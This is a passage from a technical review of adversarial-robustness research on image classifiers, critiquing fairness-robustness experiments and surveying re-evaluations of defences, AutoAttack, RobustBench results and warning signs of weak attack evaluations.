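The proposed explanation is that fairness training brings images closer to the decision boundary. That distance is hard to compute for a deep network, so Tran and colleagues used the gap between the two highest class probabilities instead. This gap fell sharply as λ rose. In one UTKFace comparison, a CNN trained with λ = 1 had more even accuracy across ethnic groups than the ordinary CNN but a smaller average probability gap.

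The gap measures confidence, which can change without the decision boundary moving. If a two-class network gives the true class a logit 4 higher than the other class, the probabilities are about 0.98 and 0.02, so the gap is 0.96. Dividing all logits by four reduces the gap to 0.46 but leaves the boundary in place.

The fairness penalty itself can push the network toward lower confidence, because raising the loss of the best-served groups can lower the training objective. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, half of them with above-average loss, and λ = 1. Raising the loss of one of the better-served classes by 0.1 then lowers the training objective by 0.09. The network can do this by assigning lower probabilities to correct labels in that class, without misclassifying any more images. The estimated distance to the boundary would fall even if no image had moved closer to it.

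The group-loss method has no such incentive, yet Tran and colleagues report that the estimated distance fell under it too, so the incentive cannot explain all of their results. But a network that concentrates on its hardest groups may still become less confident on the others. An attack that searches for the smallest change that causes each image to be misclassified would give a better estimate, and the library Tran and colleagues used included several such attacks.

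Lower confidence could also make the fair network's measured boundary error higher than the ordinary network's, even if the two are equally robust. If the ordinary network is so confident that some of its gradients round to zero, RFGSM will miss adversarial examples on it that a similar attack would find on the less confident fair network. Counting the images with zero gradients in each network would show whether this happened.

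### Missing settings and two different norms

Tran and colleagues ran their attacks with Torchattacks on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They do not report the size α of the random step, the number of gradient steps or the library version. Because the library's RFGSM routine can take one step or many, readers cannot tell whether the main attack was single-step.

The missing α matters most in a sweep over ε, because the routine doesn't work as an attack when ε is less than or equal to α. If a researcher changed only ε, the early default of α = 8/255 would invalidate the results for every ε up to 8/255, while the later default would invalidate only those up to 2/255. Nothing suggests that Tran and colleagues made this mistake, but readers need to know α to rule it out.

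Their second attack was PGD, the standard iterative attack, but it cannot serve as a check on RFGSM because they limited PGD by the ℓ2 norm and RFGSM by the ℓ∞ norm. If both attacks had the same ℓ∞ budget, a properly working PGD should cause at least as many errors as RFGSM, and a large difference would show how much RFGSM missed. Changing every value of a 48 by 48 colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 2.6, so an ℓ2 attack with a smaller budget cannot reach many of the images that RFGSM may use.

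For the penalty method, the network sometimes changed along with the attack:

| Network | Datasets attacked with ℓ∞ RFGSM | Datasets attacked with ℓ2 PGD |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | UTKFace, CIFAR-10 | UTKFace |
| ResNet-50 | UTKFace, Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST |

On CIFAR-10, for example, RFGSM ran on VGG-13 and PGD on ResNet-50. (VGG-13 does not appear with Fashion-MNIST because the images are too small for some of its filters.)

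The ℓ2 results still provide separate evidence. Tran and colleagues report that the conflict between fairness and robustness also appears under PGD, which makes it less likely to be specific to one attack. But zero gradients would weaken both attacks, so agreement between them does not rule out a difference caused by confidence.

### Fairness combined with PGD training

Tran and colleagues also trained ethnicity classifiers for fairness and robustness together. They replaced the ordinary loss with the loss on PGD examples and added a penalty, computed on unchanged images, for differences between each group's loss and the overall loss. They varied λ and the PGD training budget, ε*.

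A larger ε* lowered robust error at every value of λ they tried, so adversarial training still protected networks that were also trained for fairness. The larger ε* also greatly increased natural error. Raising λ lowered the average distance to the boundary, which they again estimated from confidence. They conclude that achieving fairness, robustness and accuracy together is difficult.

The 2024 version states a different objective, which keeps the ordinary loss and adds the loss on PGD examples. This gives robustness less relative weight, and the two formulas would generally produce different networks. The 2024 version also leaves out the plot of distance to the boundary.

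Tran and colleagues suggest that their results cast doubt on the method in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, which also combines fairness and robustness. That method tries to equalise both natural error and boundary error across classes, while Tran and colleagues penalise only differences between groups on unchanged images. A network can keep that penalty low and still be much easier to attack on one group than another, so their experiment provides little evidence about a method that directly targets differences in vulnerability.

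Their experiments use RFGSM as the default attack, and its single-step form is a relatively weak test of PGD-trained networks. The larger PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues was about 10 percentage points more accurate under plain FGSM, also a single-step attack, than under 20 steps of PGD. If the gap is similar here, the true robust errors of the combined networks are well above the measured values, although a larger ε* would probably still help.

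### Is the ramp loss's benefit real?

Tran and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss with the ramp loss, which limits the influence of badly misclassified images. This reduced both natural and boundary error for networks with λ above zero. They report that in the vast majority of their tests, which covered VGG-13 and ResNet-50 under both RFGSM and ℓ2 PGD, the resulting networks were fairer and more robust than those trained with cross-entropy.

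The improvements in fairness and natural error do not depend on any attack, so gradient masking cannot have produced them. Only the improvement in boundary error needs further checking. The ramp loss is flat once y·s exceeds 1, where s is the classifier's score and y is 1 or −1. At y·s = 3, for example, its slope is zero, while the logarithmic loss still has a slope of about −0.05. An attack maximising the ramp loss would therefore have no gradient to follow on such an image.

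An attacker can avoid this by maximising cross-entropy, whatever loss the developer used in training. That is the usual practice, but Tran and colleagues do not state which loss their attacks maximised. If it was cross-entropy, high confidence may have biased the comparison against the ramp loss. The ramp loss stops falling once y·s reaches 1, while cross-entropy keeps falling as the score rises. Networks trained with cross-entropy would then be more likely to have gradients that round to zero, and RFGSM would underestimate their boundary error. This reasoning applies to two classes, and the formula Tran and colleagues print does not cover the five ethnic categories, nine age ranges or ten image classes in their experiments.

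Curvature could also cause masking, since the ramp loss does not keep a network's gradients consistent near an image. The gains under ℓ2 PGD are some evidence against this explanation, because an iterative attack can follow a changing gradient.

An evaluator could test for gradient masking directly by attacking both kinds of fair network with many steps of ℓ∞ PGD from several random starts, using the difference between logits as the loss. The evaluator could also run SPSA, which doesn't use the network's gradients, and transfer adversarial examples from the cross-entropy network to the ramp-loss network. If the ramp-loss network lost its lead under these attacks, masking would be the likely reason. A lead that survived at the same ε would be strong evidence that the network is more robust.

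### Measuring robustness group by group

In the Gaussian model, the entire increase in boundary error occurred in the group for which the ordinary classifier had worked best. An average doesn't show which groups the increase affects, so checking this in a neural network requires measuring boundary error separately for each group.

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, developed a way to measure each group's robustness in ordinary networks. A group's robust accuracy at a budget of τ is the share of its images that the network labels correctly and that lie further than τ from the decision boundary. The area under the curve of robust accuracy against τ is the group's average distance to the boundary, with mislabelled images counted as zero. Without this rule, mislabelled images far from the boundary would raise the average.

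They summarise the difference between a group and everyone else as the relative difference between the two areas. A value of −0.2 means the group's area is 20% smaller. They call a substantial difference between groups "robustness bias".

The distances have to be estimated for deep networks. Nanda and colleagues used two iterative attacks that look for the smallest ℓ2 change, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Any adversarial example these attacks find gives an upper bound on the distance. For a lower bound, they used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. This method can guarantee, with high probability, that no change below a certain size alters the vote, but the guarantee applies only to the voting classifier, not to the original network.

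The researchers checked the estimates on a simple linear model, for which they could compute exact distances. They compared 151 groups of images, defined by class, gender or ethnicity, from five datasets. Each attack correctly identified whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 cases (83%), and randomised smoothing did so in 101 (67%). Guessing would be right about half the time. Many of the mistakes may involve groups that barely differ from the rest, but the result shows that even iterative attacks can get a comparison between groups backwards.

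On five kinds of convolutional network, the two attacks agreed on the direction in 708 of 755 comparisons, or 94%. They agreed with each other more often than they matched the exact answer on the linear model. Because both attacks follow gradients, they can be wrong in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the 94% suggests.

When the networks predicted age from UTKFace photographs, every network's predictions were less robust for Black faces than for others, and predictions for Asian faces were more robust. Predictions for people aged 40 to 60 were also consistently less robust, while the results for those aged 15 to 25 varied between networks. Nanda and colleagues conclude that robustness bias depends on both the data and the model. Like Tran and colleagues, they call predicting age from a face a flawed task and use it only as an illustration.

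These networks had no fairness training, so the results are not evidence for or against the claim that such training makes networks easier to attack. They show that groups can differ in robustness even without a fairness penalty. An experiment on fairness training would therefore need to measure each group's curve with and without the penalty. Predicting age while comparing ethnic groups, as Nanda and colleagues did, would also fill the main gap in Tran and colleagues' design, because each ethnic group contains people of all ages.

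Nanda and colleagues also tried a training penalty on the difference between groups in the share of images farther than a given distance from the decision boundary. It reduced their measures of robustness bias, so a fairness penalty can target robustness rather than only errors on unchanged images.

### Attacks on other fair classifiers

Chai and Wang attacked networks that had been trained for fairness in several ways, mostly using their own fairness attack, which widens the gap between groups' average scores. They used three tabular datasets and one image dataset, CelebA. On CelebA, small fully connected networks predicted gender, and the protected groups were younger and older people.

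One study compared an ordinary network with three that used fairness methods. One method changed the training labels, another added a fairness constraint during training, and the third adjusted the predictions afterwards. Under the fairness attack, the gaps between groups rose sharply in all four networks. Adversarial training against ordinary accuracy attacks helped, and combining it with any of the three fairness methods helped further.

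For attacks on accuracy, Chai and Wang compared the ordinary network only with one trained on fairness-attack examples. The second network was more robust, but some protection would be expected because its training was a form of adversarial training. They did not run an accuracy attack on the three networks that had fairness training alone, which is the comparison needed to assess Tran and colleagues' claim. The published version by Chai and colleagues also reports better robustness to both kinds of attack for a method that includes adversarial training.

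The best-specified attack on a fairness-trained model is on tabular data. Rivas and Frank added a limit on demographic disparity to PGD training for models that predict income. They report the attack's number of steps, step size, random start and budget, and they repeated each experiment with three seeds. At ε = 0.3, the limit lowered a small neural network's balanced accuracy from 74.2% to 71.1% under attack and from 77.5% to 74.3% on unchanged inputs. The attack therefore lowered balanced accuracy by about the same amount with the limit (3.2 points) as without it (3.3 points).

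The attack success rate on that network changed from 3.30% to 3.03%, which is well within the variation between seeds. The fairness limit therefore made the model less accurate but not detectably easier to attack. This differs from what Tran and colleagues found, but the experiments also differed in almost every other way. Rivas and Frank compared men and women, with high and low earners in each group, and used demographic parity as the fairness criterion. They tested fairness limits only in combination with PGD training.

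On UTKFace, the ethnicity classifier in *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* correctly classified 94.7% of Black faces and 90.4% of White faces, but only 70.7% of Indian faces and 13.6% of those labelled "Other". A fairness penalty would have to narrow these gaps. The "Other" label covers people who have little in common visually, and a network may be unable to learn it well from the available images. If so, equalising the error rates would mostly mean making more mistakes on everyone else. The thesis also sets out to study a fairness method, but its FGSM and PGD results are for the ordinary network and are not broken down by ethnic group.

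No published study appears to have repeated Tran and colleagues' comparison using a strong ℓ∞ attack, such as AutoAttack or PGD with many steps and restarts. Later work still cites the result without this qualification. For example, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites Tran and colleagues as showing that fairness interventions can reduce the average distance to the boundary and so make models more vulnerable. Tran and colleagues' theorem does show that the distance can shrink for the Gaussian model, but for neural networks the evidence that it shrinks is the gap in class probabilities.

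### Adversarial training widens gaps between classes

There is stronger experimental evidence for the reverse effect, that adversarial training can make accuracy less even across classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* compared ordinary and PGD-trained versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where all classes are equally common. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, the PGD-trained network correctly classified 67% of automobiles but only 17% of cats. PGD training also widened the gap on unchanged images, raising error from 1.8% to 6.1% for automobiles and from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats. The same pattern appeared with another architecture, on SVHN, and under ℓ2 adversarial training.

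The ordinary network had 100% robust error on every class because every image had an adversarial example at 8/255, so this result can't show whether some classes were more vulnerable than others. The distances that Nanda and colleagues measured show that an ordinary network's vulnerability can differ between groups at smaller budgets. PGD training may therefore, in addition to creating new differences, reveal some at 8/255 that were previously visible only at smaller budgets. This does not explain the wider gap in natural error.

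Ma, Wang and Liu found in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* that differences in robust accuracy between classes grow as the perturbation budget used in training increases. In the networks that Tran and colleagues trained for both fairness and robustness, PGD training therefore pushes the classes' error rates further apart as ε* rises, and the fairness penalty has to offset a larger gap.

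Several methods try to narrow the gaps between classes. The method in *To be Robust or to be Fair* gives more weight to classes whose natural or boundary error is too far above average. In *FAIR-TAT*, Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024) aim training attacks more often at classes that the network tends to confuse with others. Their tests include AutoAttack. In *Sy-FAR*, Najjar, Ronen and Sharif (2025) argue that perfect equality between classes may be unrealistic in applications such as face recognition, where attacks from some classes or groups are often easier than from others.

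## Re-evaluations of published robustness claims

Nobody appears to have repeated the fairness experiments with a stronger attack, but researchers have attacked dozens of published defences again. Much of this work was done in three studies from 2018 to 2020, which tested the models under the limits of the original robustness claims.

### Obfuscated gradients, 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven owed their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The table shows five of them, with ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255 except for the image transformations, which their developers had tested under the ℓ2 norm.

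| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Stochastic activation pruning, CIFAR-10 | tested with one gradient step only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Image transformations, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

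Stochastic activation pruning is the clearest case of a defence whose failure a single-step test had hidden. It randomly switches off some of the network's units each time the network classifies an image, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. An attack step computed from one random draw may be ineffective under another. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step of an iterative attack, a method called expectation over transformation, and fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode.

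Thermometer encoding had passed a test with a short iterative attack. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues kept the true encoding in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth ramp in the backward pass. Under this attack, the version with adversarial training did worse than PGD training without the encoding, which kept 47% accuracy. Its developers had trained it on seven steps of a weaker attack designed for the encoding, and it had learned to resist only that attack.

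Approximating the backward pass in the same way reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, close to the roughly 10% that Uesato and colleagues found with SPSA. The two attacks obtain their directions in quite different ways, so it is unlikely that both figures are artefacts of the attack method. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for the two defences without obfuscated gradients, PGD training and a variant of it.

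### Adaptive attacks, 2020

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack evaluation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, reducing most to the accuracy of an undefended baseline model.

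The re-evaluations used simpler attacks than the original papers did, and only known techniques. Developers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without checking whether it suited the new one. Some had maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for misclassification, so even a perfect search could have ended on an image the model still labelled correctly, a problem that adding steps or restarts does not fix.

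Three of the thirteen defences also appear in Croce and Hein's tests, which give comparable figures on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255. Robust accuracy fell from 52.4% to 18.5% for k-winners-take-all, from 31.4% to zero for a defence that replaced the cross-entropy loss in training, and from 52.8% to 26.3% for ME-Net with adversarial training. ME-Net's developers had used restarts, but these cannot help much when every restart follows an unreliable gradient.

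### AutoAttack's four components

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to work without tuning for each model. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as an error if any of them succeeds.

| Component | How it searches | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 100 steps of Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss | a badly chosen step size |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits | gradients that vanish in confident models |
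| Targeted FAB | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, looking for the smallest harmful change | losses that are hard to maximise, and some masked gradients |
| Square Attack | 5,000 random trials, keeping changes that help; sees only the class scores | masked or missing gradients |

In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, and then at shorter intervals. It halves its step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving the step size, it continues from the best image found so far.

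The second component uses a targeted form of the scale-free loss described earlier. If t is the target class and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits, the attack maximises

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − ½(z₃ + z₄)).

### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, including eight where it was more than 30. More than half of the models lost less than five points, so most of the original tests had overestimated robustness slightly, and a minority were badly wrong. Randomised defences did worse, with drops of more than 10 points in seven of nine tests.

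The accuracies of four CIFAR-10 models, again at about 8/255, show why one attack is not enough:

| Model | Published | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Wang and Zhang | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Replaced cross-entropy loss | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
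| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the PGD-trained model, the three gradient attacks give accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. On Wang and Zhang's model, APGD-CE reproduces the published figure almost exactly, but the targeted attacks nearly halve it. Five CIFAR-10 models in the study follow this pattern, with 57% to 71% accuracy under APGD-CE and 27% to 37% under AutoAttack. APGD-CE already takes 100 well-chosen steps, so the problem was probably the choice of loss and target rather than the length of the attack.

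The most successful attack on k-winners-take-all is the one that doesn't use gradients. This network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a small change in the image makes the output jump. FAB, which relies on gradients of the logits, found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.3%, the same as on unchanged images.

These errors also changed the ranking. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at exactly 8/255, one by Zhang and Xu had the highest published robust accuracy, 68.7%. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 36.5% and it ranked seventeenth, behind the much older PGD-trained network.

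AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy in every case but one, where its result was within 0.03 points of the published figure. The original evaluation of that model used 200 steps of a PGD variant from each of 180 starts, or 36,000 steps per image. A PGD variant with enough steps and starts can therefore match AutoAttack on some models.

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack, an automated set of attacks, but they call it a minimal test, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. A fixed set of attacks can expose many bad evaluations and still miss a weakness specific to one defence.

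### The current leaders on RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) maintains a public ranking based on AutoAttack. It accepts only models that have usable gradients, are deterministic and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying, which would exclude several of the defences from 2018. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

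The newest models in the ℓ∞ tables date from 2024:

| Data and budget | Model | Date | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson) | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | June 2024 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR Swin-L | December 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L (Liu) | February 2023 | 78.92% | 59.56% |

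*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the Bartoldson model first on CIFAR-10 in June 2026. The best CIFAR-10 model from March 2021 has 66.56% robust accuracy, and the top result rose by about seven points over the next three years. On ImageNet, the top two models differ by six images out of 5,000, too few to say which is more robust.

*MeanSparse* (2024) adds a step to an already trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Its developers designed an adaptive attack that penalises changes to the affected features. On a small test network, this attack was stronger than 50 steps of PGD, but much of the gain in robustness remained. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the large model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 75.28%, which would put it first, but RobustBench now lists it second, at 73.10%. Croce and colleagues publish the lowest accuracy anyone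 has demonstrated there, including results from outside attacks, so a stronger attack is the likely reason for the drop.

Bunzel focuses on the drawbacks of this robustness. Robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 are on average 7.6 points less accurate on unchanged images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Re-evaluations can also be wrong. In 2024, researchers reported reducing the accuracy of the multi-resolution self-ensemble defence to nearly zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) found that the attack code had changed pixels by up to 160/255, twenty times the stated limit. With the limit enforced, the defence was weaker than its developers had hoped but far from broken. Checking the largest pixel change in the finished images, which takes one line of code,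 would have caught the error.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) name unverified code, mismatched models and unequal computing budgets as three common faults. Their benchmark, AttackBench, tests and ranks attack implementations under equal conditions.

PGD can misrank two published models even with 100 steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, from November 2026, tested RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. A WideResNet-50-2 had higher accuracy than a small transformer, XCiT-S12, under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%). The AutoAttack gap is only seven images, but RobustBench's larger test gives the same order, 40.6% to 41.8%.

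Researchers now also study how to automate adaptive attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents built on language models could break published defences without help. Their main agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. These results are for models from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

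### Four warning signs

The guidelines of Carlini and colleagues list results that a working attack should not produce. Most follow from the principle that an attacker with more steps, more knowledge or a larger budget should never do worse than one with less, because the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one.

When a single-step attack beats an iterative one, the iterative attack may have stopped at a low local maximum of the loss near the image, which one long step passes over, or its code may be faulty. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, for example, Auto-PGD does worse than FGSM at the largest perturbation budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss on one image after every step and trying smaller steps if progress is erratic.

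**A transfer attack beats a white-box one.** If examples computed on another model do more harm, the target's gradients are pointing the wrong way. The thermometer encoding paper reported such a result, with 80% accuracy under its white-box attack and 67% under examples transferred from another model. An attack that uses no gradients gives a similar test. If it beats the white-box attack, the white-box attack is incomplete, though the model is not necessarily fragile. Square Attack, the gradient-free component of AutoAttack, was the strongest of the four components on eight of Croce and Hein's nine MNIST models. One of the eight was the PGD-trained model, where Square Attack left 88.6% accuracy and the best gradient attack left 90.6%.

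Error should approach 100% as ε grows, because an attacker with no limit could replace the image with one from another class. If error levels off well below 100%, the search may have no gradient to follow, or its steps may be too short to use the full perturbation budget. The same reasoning rules out some robustness claims without running an attack. For MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is below 9, so no model can have a median robustness above that distance.

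Random changes to an image mostly cancel out, so they should do far less harm than a gradient step. If random noise within the budget fools the model where a gradient attack has failed, harmful changes must be fairly common and the attack must be missing them. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random points on about a hundred images. For R+FGSM, comparing the attack with pure noise of size ε is especially useful because it shows whether the gradient step contributes anything.

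Evaluators should make these comparisons image by image, since two attacks with the same average success rate can fail on different images. If the comparisons reveal no problems, that is only weak evidence that a defence is robust. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on their evaluation checklist, and Croce and Hein found inadequate evaluations even in papers that had tried to follow it.

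### What a single-step test saves

For a test on 10,000 images, the table multiplies images, steps and starts:

| Attack | Calculation | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10,000 × 1 × 1 | 10,000 |
| R+FGSM, ten restarts | 10,000 × 1 × 10 | 100,000 |
| PGD, 50 steps, ten restarts | 10,000 × 50 × 10 | 5,000,000 |

On hardware that computes 5,000 gradients a second, these take 2 seconds, 20 seconds and about 17 minutes. An evaluator can skip images on which an earlier start fooled the classifier. If the first PGD run succeeds on half the images and later runs succeed on no more, the total drops to 2.75 million gradients.

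Seventeen minutes is manageable for one model, but the time saved matters in large sweeps. With 20 models and ten values of ε, PGD needs a billion gradients, or about 56 hours. R+FGSM needs 20 million gradients, or 67 minutes, if α changes with ε. FGSM can reuse one gradient per image for every ε, so it needs only 200,000 gradients, or 40 seconds. Using fewer gradients also speeds up adversarial training.

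Ten restarts of R+FGSM are harder to justify. They use 100,000 gradients, enough for one run of ten-step PGD, which can correct its direction at each step. When the loss is nearly linear, restarting with new random signs barely changes the result.

A single-step test is also enough to reject a fragile model. Its error rate is a lower bound on robust error, so a model with 30% accuracy under FGSM cannot meet a requirement of 60% robust accuracy, whatever the results of further attacks. The longer test is necessary only for models that pass, and only on the images they still classify correctly under FGSM.

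*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used a simpler protocol than AutoAttack because AutoAttack pushed nearly all the ordinary models in the study below 10% accuracy, leaving little to compare. Both protocols led to the same conclusions for nearly all the training methods and architectures compared. But a weaker attack can separate models with such low accuracy merely by missing a different share of each model's adversarial examples. Running AutoAttack at a smaller ε would also separate the models, without that risk.

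FGSM is still commonly used as one of several tests. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports it alongside PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, which is consistent with the guidelines.

### Selection and certified bounds

The failure rates in these studies do not estimate how often robustness claims fail in general. Athalye and colleagues covered the defences at one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. In their 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences that each illustrated a different idea, and reported every one. That all thirteen failed is striking, but they were not a random sample. Croce and Hein depended on developers to supply models or code, and several did not reply. Attempts that fail to break a defence are also probably less likely to be published. Nearly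 all the models were meant to resist attack, and many failures occurred because the defence itself interfered with the gradients. Networks trained only for accuracy or fairness have no such component, although high confidence can still interfere with their gradients.

Surviving all these attacks does not guarantee robustness, since the next attack may succeed. A certified bound gives a lower limit on robust accuracy by proving that, for at least a given share of the test images, no change within the budget alters the label. For one MNIST model at ε = 0.3, Croce and Hein report a certified bound of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. True robust accuracy on those images must lie between the two, a range of 0.64 points. The developers' own attack had left accuracy at 96.38%, which is at least 2.4 points too high.

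Such close agreement is rare. Developers usually have to design a network for certification, and the proof covers only the images tested. Randomised smoothing works on larger networks, but according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it needs a lot of computation and typically certifies robustness only to changes smaller than those people already fail to notice.
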